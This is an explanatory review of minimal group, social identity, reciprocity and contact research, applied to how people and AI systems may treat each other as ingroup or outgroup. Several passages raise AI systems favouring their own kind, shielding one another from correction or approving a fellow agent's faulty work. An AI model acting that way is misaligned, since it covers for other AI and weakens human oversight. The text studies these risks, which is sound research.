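# Ingroup formation between humans and AI systems: what minimal group, shared identity and contact research predicts

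## How people form groups on arbitrary grounds, and how the boundary can be moved

Ingroup formation is the process by which people come to treat some others as members of their own group, the ingroup, and the rest as an outgroup. Social psychologists have studied it for most of a century, chiefly to understand prejudice between nations, races and religions. One of their best-known findings is that people favour their own group even when it was formed arbitrarily. Strangers who learn that a coin toss has put them in the same group will, on average, give each other more money than they give to people in the other group. Psychologists call this ingroup favouritism, which means treating people better than outsiders because they belong to one's own group.

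People talk to AI systems, work beside them and hand tasks over to them, and AI systems increasingly deal with one another. Whether the parties treat each other as "us" or "them" could affect how well people and AI cooperate. It could also affect oversight, the ability of people (or AI systems acting for them) to check, correct and stop an AI system. Someone who regards a system as a teammate may check its work less strictly, and AI systems that favoured their own kind might shield one another from correction. Much of the thinking on these questions borrows from research on humans, particularly a type of experiment that Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, introduced around 1970.

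### Tajfel's experiments

The leading explanation of hostility between groups at that time was competition for scarce resources. Muzafer Sherif had supported it with field studies at boys' holiday camps, where a competition that only one side could win was enough to break up existing friendships. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) agreed that conflicts of interest cause hostility but argued that it can also arise without them. Tajfel had originally planned to create groups with as little content as possible, then add content until discrimination appeared, but the boys in the experiments discriminated before he had added any.

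Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes an experiment on sixty-four schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, all from one school, who came to the laboratory in groups of eight. Each boy estimated the number of dots flashed onto a screen. The experimenters then told some boys they were "overestimators" and others they were "underestimators" (in other sessions the labels were "accurate" and "inaccurate"). They had assigned the labels at random, regardless of the boys' estimates.

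Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of allocation matrices, which are tables of paired payoffs. From each matrix he picked one pair, which set how much two other boys would get, in tenths of a penny. He knew the recipients only by code number and group. The boys divided the money fairly when both recipients came from the same group, whether their own or the other one, but when the recipients came from different groups, a large majority gave more to the boy from their own.

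In a second experiment the boys judged twelve paintings, and the experimenters assigned them, again at random, to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group". The new matrices had thirteen columns, with an equal split in the middle, so that the experimenters could tell from a boy's choice what he was trying to achieve. Many boys passed over the columns that would have given the most to everyone combined. They also tended to prefer a larger lead over the other group to a larger sum for their own.

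Tajfel published the first results in 1970 in *Scientific American*, under the title *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published a full report in 1971, *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, in which they stressed that the boys had no personal interest in the outcome of their own choices and no earlier hostility to act on. Researchers now call the design the minimal group paradigm. Anonymity keeps friendships and grudges from affecting the choices, and no boy can allocate money to himself. But every boy knew that the others were filling in booklets too and that their choices would decide his own pay, and critics later built a rival explanation on this.

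Another early objection was that the boys might have favoured people who shared their taste in painting, so that the effect came from similarity and not from group membership. Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by telling participants that they had been assigned to groups by chance, and the favouritism persisted. Being in the same random group had a stronger effect than sharing a preference without being in the same group.

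The other objection was that participants guessed what the experimenters wanted and obliged. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports participants wrote after the sessions, very few had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act in line with it. They also argued that even if a passing mention of groups is enough to make people think they ought to compete, one still has to explain why, since they could as easily have shared equally or worked together to get the most money from the experimenter. This reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out that the experiments trigger a learned norm about how group members behave.

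### An allocation matrix worked through

*Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) gives the matrix below, which is often used in this research. The upper row shows the ingroup member's payoffs. The rows for the lead and the total are explanatory additions that participants do not see.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
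|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingroup member gets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Outgroup member gets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Ingroup lead | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 |

A participant who wants equality picks column 7, where both recipients get 13. One who wants the largest joint profit picks column 13, where the total is 44. Column 13 also gives the ingroup member the most possible, 19, but it gives the outgroup member 25. A participant who wants the largest difference in favour of the ingroup picks column 1, where the ingroup member gets six points more than the outgroup member but twelve fewer than in column 13. In an illustration from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a boy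 picks column 2, giving 8 points to his own group and 3 to the other, although he could have given 13 to each.

A single choice is hard to interpret, so each participant also gets the same matrix with the recipients swapped. The ingroup member's payoffs now run from 1 to 25. Column 13 gives the ingroup member 25 and the outgroup member 19, so it yields the largest joint profit, the largest ingroup profit and the largest lead over the outgroup. Column 7 still gives both members the same amount.

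Comparing the two versions gives a pull score, a number from −12 to 12 for how far one strategy draws choices away from another. Each choice first gets a score from 0 to 12 for how fully it carries out a strategy. Then:

pull of difference on profit = (profit score when the two strategies agree) − (profit score when they conflict)

If a participant picks column 11 in the swapped version, where every goal except equality favors columns further to the right, the choice scores 10 for profit and 10 for difference. In the version printed above, the same participant picks column 4, which gives 10 to the ingroup and 7 to the outgroup. Column 4 is three steps from the left, so it scores 3 for profit and 9 for difference. The pull of difference on profit is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, and the pull of profit on difference is 10 − 9 = 1. This participant gave up a good deal of profit to keep the ingroup ahead,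 but hardly any of the lead to increase profit. A participant who chose column 7 both times would score zero on both pulls. Blank treats the remainder after subtracting both pulls from 12 as the pull of fairness, which here is 12 − 7 − 1 = 4. A negative pull of difference means that a participant put the outgroup ahead.

In this matrix the largest ingroup profit and the largest joint profit always fall in the same column, so researchers use other matrices to separate them. *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Lemyre and Smith, 1985) prints one in which the ingroup member's payoff falls from 19 to 7 as the outgroup member's rises from 1 to 25. The left end (19 and 1) gives the ingroup the most money and the biggest lead, and the right end (7 and 25) gives the largest total. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice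 Meaningfulness* (Dishon, Oldmeadow and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard set of three pairs of matrices. One pair sets ingroup favouritism, meaning the ingroup's profit and lead together, against joint profit. Another sets the ingroup's lead against both ingroup and joint profit, and the last sets equality against ingroup favouritism.

Actual pull scores are usually well short of 12. Among Lemyre and Smith's participants who were free to divide points between the groups as they liked, the average pull of favouritism on joint profit lay somewhere between 1.4 and 4.9 (the 95 per cent confidence interval). An average like this can also hide large differences between people. Blank sorted 32 participants by the strategy that dominated their choices and found that fairness dominated for about half. Seven went mainly for the largest ingroup lead, and two for a lead for the outgroup. The average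 pull of difference on profit was only 0.67, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though a fifth of the participants were discriminating as their main strategy. (Picking columns at random also looks like fairness on this scoring, as Blank points out, so the fair half may include some people who were not trying.)

Tajfel and Turner themselves called fairness an influential strategy, so the finding should not be overstated. Arbitrary groups shift the average partly because a minority of people discriminate strongly, while many others still divide things equally. Critics have also complained that the matrices mix strategies together and offer too few options, and some researchers have switched to simpler tasks or economic games.

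### Social identity and salience

Tajfel and Turner's explanation, social identity theory, starts from the idea that part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of their groups. A group is rich, clever or successful only in comparison with other groups, so people look for comparisons in which their own does better.

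In a minimal group experiment, one group can come out ahead only by getting more money than the other. The theory thus explains the oddest result, that people will take less for their own group in order to beat the other. Choosing column 1 makes sense if the points are a score rather than income. Tajfel and Turner distinguished this social competition, which is over relative standing, from realistic competition over things that both sides need.

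They thought a label would produce bias only if people saw the membership as part of who they were, the situation allowed a comparison on something that mattered to them, and the outgroup was worth comparing with. Turner tested some of this on 144 male undergraduates, who discussed a topic in groups of three and then rated their own group's work against another's. Arts students, who had been led to think that verbal intelligence was important for them, showed more bias than science students, who had not. Contrary to the common intuition that difference divides people, bias was also stronger on some measures against a similar outgroup than against a dissimilar one.

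Turner and colleagues later developed the point about situations into a theory of salience, which is how active a group distinction is in a person's current situation. Everyone belongs to many groups, but most of those memberships are inactive at any given time. On this theory, a distinction becomes salient when a person is ready to use it, through habit or because of a current goal, and when it fits the situation. It fits when the people on each side differ less among themselves than they do from the people on the other side. For example, a nurse's profession is not salient on a ward round with other nurses, but it becomes salient in a meeting where all the nurses want one thing and all the doctors want another.

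Lemyre and Smith tested the claim about self-esteem directly with 135 Canadian undergraduates. Some of the students were assigned to a "Red" group by drawing a slip of paper. Some of these then divided points between Red and a "Blue" group before filling in a self-esteem questionnaire, while others filled in the questionnaire first or could not favour either side. Students in the Red group who had been able to discriminate before the questionnaire reported higher self-esteem than those who had not, as the theory predicts. But students who belonged to no group and went straight to the questionnaire also reported relatively high self-esteem. Lemyre and Smith suggested that being put into a group may itself be slightly threatening, and that favouring the group restores self-esteem rather than raising it above its starting level.

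### Favours expected in return

Toshio Yamagishi, a social psychologist at Hokkaido University in Japan, and his colleagues based their account of ingroup favouritism on the fact that participants in Tajfel's design cannot allocate money to themselves but can receive it from others. If a participant expects members of his own group to favour one another, then favouring them is his side of an exchange. The researchers call this bounded generalised reciprocity. It is generalised because the return may come from any member of the group, regardless of who received the original favour, and bounded because people expect it only within the group.

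*Social exchange and solidarity* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2009) describes generosity within the group as a default that people apply without calculating, unless something clearly shows that it is out of place. Someone who is seen as unhelpful to the group can lose a lot, while someone who helps when nobody would have noticed loses little, so it is safer to err on the generous side. Yamagishi argued that the habit can also sustain itself, because favouring one's own group becomes sensible when most people do it.

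The two explanations make different predictions when recipients cannot return a favour. Social identity theory predicts that people will favour their group whenever they know who belongs to it, whatever the recipients know or do, while the reciprocity account predicts that they will stop once they see that no return is possible. In 1993, Karp and colleagues had participants allocate rewards as usual but made each participant's own pay independent of anyone else's allocations, and the favouritism disappeared.

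A neater method is to vary who knows which group each person belongs to. In 1997 Jin and Yamagishi had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by keeping their money but both do better if both give. In one condition both players knew each other's group. In the other, the participant knew both memberships and knew that the partner did not, so the partner could not favour them as a fellow member. Participants favoured their own group when both players knew the memberships, but treated the two groups alike when only they knew.

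Yamagishi and Mifune repeated the comparison with 133 first-year students in same-sex sessions. In each game, a student had 100 yen and chose how much to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled the gift. In some games the student did not know the partner's group, and these served as the baseline. When group membership was common knowledge, men gave about 14 yen more than the baseline to an ingroup partner and about 2 yen more to an outgroup partner. Women gave about 10 yen more to an ingroup partner and almost nothing extra to an outgroup partner.

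When only the student knew the groups, women treated ingroup and outgroup partners alike. Men still favoured the ingroup, even though they no longer expected ingroup partners to give more than others. The reciprocity account predicts the women's result but not the men's. Yamagishi and Mifune attribute the remaining bias to a psychology of male coalitions, but this explanation rests on a single experiment with fewer than 70 men.

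The same data also bear on whether favouritism means liking insiders or disliking outsiders. Neither men nor women gave significantly less to the outgroup than to a partner whose group they did not know, but they gave more to their own group. This seems at odds with the behaviour of the boys who accepted less for their own group to widen the gap. The tasks differ, though, because allocators in the matrix task spend none of their own money, while students in Yamagishi and Mifune's game gave away their own yen.

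Other results are also mixed. In a further experiment with 73 participants, favouritism again vanished when the partner did not know the participant's group, but expecting a partner to cooperate was not enough on its own to raise cooperation. People seem to need to feel that they are in a group whose members do each other favours. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003) then ran the allocation task in groups whose members had ongoing dealings with each other, and the results fitted neither theory. Favouritism appeared even where the participants' own pay did not depend on the others. Experiments reported on the blog Ethical Psychology give more support to the idea that people expect a return. Children and adults used minimal groups to predict who would work with them later, and the bias could disappear when the experimenters changed that expectation. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, in *Ingroup Favoritism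 and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, still describe the role of expected cooperation as unclear.

The strongest evidence in this dispute comes from experiments that remove the chance of a returned favour and change nothing else. The bias often disappears, which shows that expected favours account for much of it in games with money. Group identity still plays a part, because the expectation depends on people seeing themselves as members of one group. The distinction matters when the partner is a machine, because the two theories then predict different results.

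### How large the effect is, and how general

A meta-analysis of many experiments found that people cooperate more with ingroup partners than with outgroup partners, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen decision about an ingroup partner will be more generous than one about an outgroup partner about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. This average covers both real and minimal groups. For children and adolescents, another meta-analysis of 20 studies with 5,268 participants found a somewhat smaller figure, d = 0.22.

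The adult results also bear on the dispute between the theories. The gap is d = 0.42 in situations where the outcome depends on both parties, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and d = 0.19 where one person decides how much to give and can get nothing back. Favouritism is also stronger when both sides know each other's group than when only one does. This is what one would expect if people favour their own group mainly because they expect something in return. But some favouritism remains even when no return is possible, and a pure reciprocity account can explain that only as habit.

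In 2017, Pechar and Kranton reviewed more than four decades of minimal group experiments to find out what makes the bias stronger or weaker. According to the summary in *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, the most dependable factor is how salient the group identity is. Bias also grows when participants believe they chose their group or that its members share a common fate. Reminders of loyalty or competition norms increase bias, and reminders of equality norms reduce it. The evidence on group status is contradictory, with some experiments finding more discrimination by high-status groups, some less, and some no difference.

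Most participants in these studies were students in rich Western countries, and there are signs that culture matters. In one comparison, Americans showed more bias than Japanese participants. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Spuntrup, 2025) used webcams to track people's eyes as they chose, and found ingroup favouritism in every country, but to very different degrees. Government effectiveness and cultural individualism both helped predict how much people discriminated, sometimes in the opposite direction to what earlier theories had implied. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) preregistered a larger project, with a target of more than 200 participants in each of more than 50 countries. It will compare the minimal group effect with favouritism towards a cousin and towards a fellow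 national, to address whether bias towards strangers with the same label has much to do with the loyalties people live by, which laboratory studies mostly leave aside.

### Drawing a wider circle

If a trivial cue can create a group, another cue might move its boundary. The American social psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built their common ingroup identity model on this idea. They proposed that people who come to see two groups as parts of one larger group will still favour insiders, but will now count the former outsiders among them.

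In an experiment that Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues published in 1989, six participants first worked in two groups of three, so that each trio could become a group. The experimenters then brought all six together and used cues such as seating and names to influence how they saw themselves. In some sessions, the two trios sat apart at the table and kept their old names. In others, members of the two trios sat in alternate seats and took one new name for all six. In a third version, each person had their own name and worked as an individual.

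Bias was lower when the six saw themselves as one group or as six individuals than when they remained two groups. In the single group, participants came to like the former outsiders more, while those who saw themselves as individuals came to like their former teammates less. Because only the single group reduced bias by making anyone better liked, Gaertner and Dovidio preferred widening the boundary to dissolving it.

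Sherif found that rival groups of boys made peace when they had to work together towards a goal that neither could reach alone, but later studies of cooperation between groups gave mixed results. One explanation, based on the model, is that cooperation reduces bias only where it makes the line between the groups less salient. Two departments that collaborate under separate names, each tracking its own contribution, may remain as rivalrous as before.

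The approach has limits. Laboratory trios have an hour of shared history, and their members lose nothing by giving up the group's name. People are much less willing to give up a nationality or a religion, and a minority may reasonably suspect that the "common" identity is simply the majority's. For such cases, Gaertner and Dovidio came to favour a dual identity, in which people keep the old group and see it as part of the new one. A wider ingroup also still has outsiders.

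### Contact between groups

The contact hypothesis is that meeting members of another group, under suitable conditions, reduces prejudice against it. Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, gave it its classic form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He named four conditions: the two groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. He did not think exposure alone would help, since neighbours can hate each other for generations.

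Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's 2006 meta-analysis covered 515 studies of the contact hypothesis. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. The average correlation was about −0.21, which means that differences in contact account for roughly 4 per cent of the differences in prejudice. The correlation was stronger where the contact had been arranged to meet Allport's conditions, at about −0.29, against −0.20 elsewhere. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not necessary.

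Most of those studies were surveys, which cannot easily show whether contact reduces prejudice, because people who dislike a group tend to avoid it. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green therefore reviewed only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day later, and found just 27. On the whole these studies supported the hypothesis, but the effects were considerably weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice than for other kinds, such as prejudice against people with disabilities. None dealt with racial or ethnic prejudice among adults over 25. Hardly any research had varied Allport's conditions systematically, so it was still largely unknown which of them matter. Paluck and her colleagues thought that contact probably does reduce prejudice but that the evidence was too thin to guide policy.

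Contact can help create a common identity, since people who cooperate as equals towards a shared goal have good reason to start thinking of themselves as one group. But pleasant dealings with one member of an outgroup may change a person's view of that member without changing their view of the group, particularly if the member seems atypical.

### Basic AI terms

Research that applies these ideas to AI usually studies language models, which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to write, answer questions and hold a conversation. A prompt is the text that a user or experimenter gives the model, and it may state which group the model belongs to or who its partner is. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, so that it becomes an assistant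 that does what the prompt asks. With step-by-step reasoning, a model writes out intermediate working before it answers. Researchers can read that working, but it does not always accurately show how the model reached its choice. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, often using tools and a memory and interacting with other agents.

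## What the theories predict when one side is a machine

An allocation experiment that includes AI recipients can test whether group labels affect how people treat machines, by comparing what people give to an AI with their own group's label and to an AI with the other group's label. It can also test whether people treat machines in general as an outgroup, by comparing what they give to an AI and to another person. Someone could give less to AI systems than to people and still favour the AI in their own group.

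Tajfel, Turner and Yamagishi developed their theories for cases where both sides are people. Extending them to machines takes some guesswork, and the guesses are of little use unless some result could prove them wrong.

### A shared label

If sorting people into groups is enough to produce favouritism, it shouldn't matter whether a group member is a person or an AI. The boys in Tajfel's Klee group knew the other members only by code number, and an AI can be identified the same way.

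The first prediction is that people will favour an AI that shares their group label over one that does not, about as much as they favour a person who shares it over a person who does not.

An experiment would count against this if labels changed how participants divided money between people but not between AI systems, provided that participants had noticed the labels on both. One complication is that the participants also all belong to the group of humans, and the AI systems do not. Seaborn (2025), in *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction*, calls "human" a superordinate identity, meaning one that contains all of a person's other groups, and points out that social identity theory gives little guidance on what happens when two parties differ at that level.

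The theory of salience partly answers this. The line between humans and machines should matter little in a dot-guessing task where human and machine guesses overlap, and should become salient in a discussion where three copies of one chatbot agree with each other and disagree with three people. However, an experimenter who finds no favouritism can always say afterwards that the human–machine line must have been more salient than the label. Prediction 1 can therefore fail only if the experimenter measures salience separately, for example by asking participants to describe the others in their own words before they share out any money.

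People may also favour an AI without seeing it as a fellow group member. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people were not divided into groups. Participants gave less to a single other person who had made a different choice from theirs, or had even just got a different result in a coin toss. A test of prediction 1 therefore has to separate sharing a group with an AI from agreeing with it.

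### Favours a machine can return

According to bounded generalised reciprocity, people favour their group because they expect something in return, so how much they favour a machine in their group should depend on what they think it can do for them.

Prediction 2 is that people will favour an AI that shares their label if it can reciprocate and has information about which group they are in, but not if it cannot reciprocate.

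Even a simple program can return a favour by giving more points to members of one group, without wanting anything. An experimenter could test the same AI recipient with and without the power to allocate money to the participant, and could also vary whether it receives the participant's group label, as Jin and Yamagishi did with human partners. If participants showed equal favouritism in every version, that would count against the prediction.

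The choice of resource also matters. Zhuang and colleagues note that an AI might benefit more from computing resources than from money, and that researchers have yet to find a resource equally useful to people and machines. A participant who gives an AI nothing may simply think the money would be wasted. This makes comparisons between AI and human recipients hard to interpret, but it affects ingroup and outgroup AIs equally.

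The theory could still hold if prediction 2 fails, because the default generosity that Yamagishi and Mifune described might extend to machines. In a single brief encounter, this version of the theory is hard to tell apart from prediction 1. Over many rounds the two should become easier to distinguish, because participants would learn that their generosity is not returned, and favouritism that depends on a return should fade.

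### Social rules applied without reflection

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers much as they treat other people, and called dealings with computers "fundamentally social and natural". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers "mindlessly", for instance by gender-stereotyping them. This view, known as the "computers are social actors" account, holds that humans evolved when only living things behaved socially, so a machine that gives similar cues sets off the same automatic responses. On this account, people can respond this way without believing that a computer has feelings.

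The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught students some facts, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the teaching on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. People soften their criticism when the person asking for it did the work, and the students seemed to do the same for a machine. But the experiment had only ten students per condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 participants and found an average rating of 5.7 on both computers.

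Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs only while a technology is new. Other explanations are possible. For example, people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite to both. Politeness is also only one of the social rules in question. Still, the replication counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way, regardless of experience.

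The account may fit chatbots better than desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the account should apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised account in which people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them, and then use those instead of the habits they use with people.

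Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that the original account has no explicit propositions to test. They propose some, beginning with how strongly different cues affect people. A face, a gesture or a human-sounding voice should be enough by itself to produce a social response, while language, size and a machine-sounding voice should have weaker and less consistent effects. So a text-only chatbot should get a weaker social response than a robot with a face.

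Prediction 3: people will apply the norm of favouring insiders to an AI that gives social cues, whatever they believe about its mind.

This prediction would be wrong if only people who think the AI has feelings or intentions favoured it, or if the favouritism disappeared among experienced users. The revised account allows for the second result, which makes it harder to disprove but less informative. Predictions 1 and 3 differ when the AI has a label but hardly any social cues. If favouritism depends on categorisation, people should still favour a recipient described only as "program 12, Klee group". If it depends on social cues, they should favour that recipient less.

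### Threat and distrust

Theories of threat predict a less friendly reception. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) suggests that people may see robots as an outgroup that poses both a realistic threat, to jobs, resources or safety, and an identity threat, to what makes the ingroup distinctive, in this case the idea that humans are unique.

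In one study, 311 Americans watched a short film about either an android built as a replica of its engineer or a small humanoid robot that was clearly not a person. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform people at tasks such as tennis and chess, and others heard only that the robots could do these tasks. The android made robots seem more threatening than the humanoid did, but only when viewers had heard that the robots could outperform people. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that robots also seemed more threatening, both to human safety and resources and to human identity, when a film presented them as able to disregard human commands. Both studies measured attitudes to robots in general after a film, so predicting how people will treat a particular machine they work with requires a further inference.

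Prediction 4: people will treat an AI more as an outsider the more capable, humanlike and independent of human commands it is.

If people treated a capable, humanlike AI as well as a clumsy, machinelike one, that would count against this prediction. The prediction also conflicts with the common assumption that making a machine more humanlike brings it closer to the ingroup. Resemblance can plausibly make it easier to feel for the machine and also blur a distinction that people care about. The second effect would fit Turner's results, in which students were more biased on some measures against an outgroup that resembled them.

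Predictions 3 and 4 are more compatible on humanlike machines than they seem. People can respond socially to a rival as well as to a friend, and Lombard and Xu count even the eerie feeling that an almost-human robot causes as a social response. Both accounts predict that people will react to the machine, so experimenters have to measure whether people favour it to tell the accounts apart.

People can also distrust AI without fearing that it will replace them. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to reject an algorithm's decisions even after seeing that it is more accurate than a human. Zhuang and colleagues combined this with the social-actors account to predict, before collecting any data, that people would discriminate between AI recipients on the same grounds as between human ones, but more strongly. They reasoned that people would apply their social habits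 to AI and that aversion would increase the resulting discrimination. This is reasonable, but aversion might just as well reduce what people give to every AI, whichever group it is in.

### Following alliances

Another theory is that people mainly track who is on whose side. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) argued in *Can race be erased?* that human ancestors lived among shifting alliances and needed to predict who would support whom. Open displays of support are rare, so people look for visible features that predict alliances, such as dress or accent. Any feature can serve, however arbitrary, but it should lose its importance once it stops predicting alliances. On this view, people notice race because it has often coincided with alliances in the societies they grew up in.

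To test this, the researchers spent less than four minutes showing participants photographs of eight young men, each paired with something he had said in an argument between two teams. Participants then had to remember who had said what. People mix up members of the same category more often than members of different ones, so the mistakes showed how participants had sorted the men. Each team had two black and two white players. When the teams also wore different-coloured shirts, sorting by team rose from 0.31 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sorting by race fell from 0.67 to 0.49.

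Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out that both versions had racially mixed teams, so comparing them showed only the effect of the shirts. He therefore included a baseline in his own experiment with the same faces and shirts but no teams. Sorting by race was 0.75 in the baseline and about 0.5 with mixed teams, and it fell more than sorting by sex did. Participants hardly noticed shirt colour until it marked a team. According to Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, peaceful cooperation can weaken sorting by race just as well, without a common enemy or team colours.

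Prediction 5: people will favour an AI that is clearly on their side over a person who is clearly on the other side.

A preference for a human opponent over an AI ally would count against this view, and so would strong favouritism based on labels that participants know are unrelated to who will support whom. The second point is where this view departs from prediction 1. On this view, Tajfel's labels worked because the boys took them as a hint about who would be on their side.

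A memory experiment of this kind with mixed teams of people and AI would be useful, but finding that participants still sort team members into humans and machines would not refute the theory. Kurzban and colleagues expected people to keep noticing sex whatever the teams were, because people can infer other useful things from it. It is also useful to know whether a colleague is a machine, since machines and people differ in what they can remember and whether they tire, so people could keep noticing the difference and still side with the machine.

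### What membership means for a language model

When the participant is a language model, the experimenter usually creates the group by writing a sentence such as "You are in Group A" into the prompt. The sentence may affect the model's choices, but the membership exists only in the prompt and ends if the experimenter deletes the sentence. A developer can also run the same model in a thousand conversations at once, assigning it to Group A in half of them and to Group B in the rest, so that the members of both groups are the same network.

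Tajfel's boys, like the model, got an arbitrary label, and they got it only a few minutes before making their choices. But the boys already had a self-image, and social identity theory explains their favouritism by saying that the label became part of it. Seaborn argues that people assign identities to present-day agents, and that the agents cannot classify themselves because machines do not yet think for themselves. That premise is disputable. Even without it, a model's choices can show that it uses the label, but not that it has a self-image for the label to improve. A questionnaire about how close the model feels to its group doesn't help much, because the answers may depend on the same sentence in the prompt that assigned the label.

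Other memberships are more durable. Developers train assistants to describe themselves as AI systems, and models do so without a reminder in the prompt. An agent with memory can carry a record of its team and past dealings from one session to the next. Favouritism based on these memberships would be closer to what psychologists mean by ingroup favouritism, because it would persist across situations.

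When a prompt assigns the model to a group with a one-line label, "ingroup" is still a usable word as long as it means only that assigned group. To check whether it means more, an experimenter can tell the model that a stranger is in Group A and ask how the stranger would divide the money. If the model gives the same answers as when it is assigned to Group A itself, it may just be reproducing what group members typically do, and loyalty isn't needed to explain its answers.

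The practical risk may be the same whether an agent approves a fellow agent's faulty work because of a line in its prompt or because of a lasting disposition. The remedies differ, because a developer can edit a prompt in seconds but has to retrain a model to change a disposition.

### Imitation, deference and role-play

Language models learn from text written by people, and much of it describes people siding with their family, team or country. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, attribute group bias in AI agents to this text. They describe the bias as a pattern that models learn without anyone programming it, which would make it hard to remove.

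Prediction 6: a model will favour recipients who share its label, whatever the label is, in roughly the way people do.

A model that split rewards evenly under meaningless labels would count against this, as would one that showed favouritism only under labels with a history of conflict, such as political parties. A model that always picked the most extreme column would also imitate people poorly, since about half of Blank's participants mainly chose fairly.

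A model that imitates the text it was trained on could favour either side when the groups are humans and AI systems. If it learns the general habit of favouring one's own kind, and it describes itself as an AI, it should favour other AI systems. But people wrote most of the training text, and when they write about humans and machines, "we" means humans. A model that learned their point of view would favour people, even if its prompt said it was an AI.

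Later training gives a more direct reason to expect AI assistants to treat people well. Developers train them to help their users, who are mostly human, and to avoid harming or demeaning people.

Prediction 7: a model's favouritism will shrink or vanish when the prompt makes clear that the outsiders are people.

Wang and colleagues think that a learned norm about humans suppresses the bias, but only when a model recognises that it is dealing with a human. If they are right, the bias should return when the model is unsure who is on the other side. This matters for oversight because an agent often receives instructions that a person or another program could have written.

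Equal bias against human and AI outsiders would refute prediction 7. If models made the same exception for people before they were trained as assistants, deference training could not explain it, and the human point of view in their original training text would be the likelier source. Experimenters can check this by testing the same model before and after assistant training.

The model may also be playing a part. It may treat a prompt about two groups and some money to divide as a story about rivals, and continue the story. Or it may recognise the set-up of Tajfel's experiments, which textbooks and websites describe at length, and reproduce their famous result. Tajfel and Turner could answer a similar objection with their participants' written reports, but a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence.

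Prediction 8: a model's choices will follow what the scene in the prompt suggests, even when the labels and payoffs stay the same.

For example, an experimenter could cast the model as a judge known for fairness in one prompt and as the treasurer of a proud club in another. The role-play explanation predicts nearly equal splits from the judge and clear favouritism from the treasurer. Similar favouritism from both would count against it. This explanation is especially easy to stretch after the fact, because almost any choice fits some reading of a scene. Experimenters can prevent that by having people read the prompts before the model is tested and write down what they expect each character to do.

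## Experiments in which people share out resources with AI

### Rewarding an AI for agreeing

Zhuang and colleagues ran a close variant of Tajfel's allocation task with an AI as the recipient. They recruited 500 people in the United States online and showed them clouds of blue dots for 1.5 seconds each. After each cloud, participants said whether it had contained more or fewer dots than a reference number. Neither answer was right, because the two numbers were always equal.

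The researchers then told each participant that they were paired with one other agent that had done the task earlier. About half were told that the agent was a person and the rest that it was an AI, though neither existed. Participants did not learn the agent's answer. Each column of the allocation matrices set two possible payoffs for this agent, one if its answer matched the participant's and one if it did not.

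People rewarded agreement whether the recipient was an AI or a human. In the AI condition, the average pull score was 3.46 for favouritism against joint profit, 3.04 for favouritism against equality and 1.26 for the largest possible difference against profit. The first score is well inside the range that Lemyre and Smith estimated for students dividing points between human groups. Scores for human recipients were almost the same, with an estimated difference between the conditions of 0.047 points (interval from −0.52 to 0.606).

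This contradicted the researchers' prediction of stronger discrimination against AI. Neither participants' trust in AI nor their familiarity with it predicted how much they discriminated.

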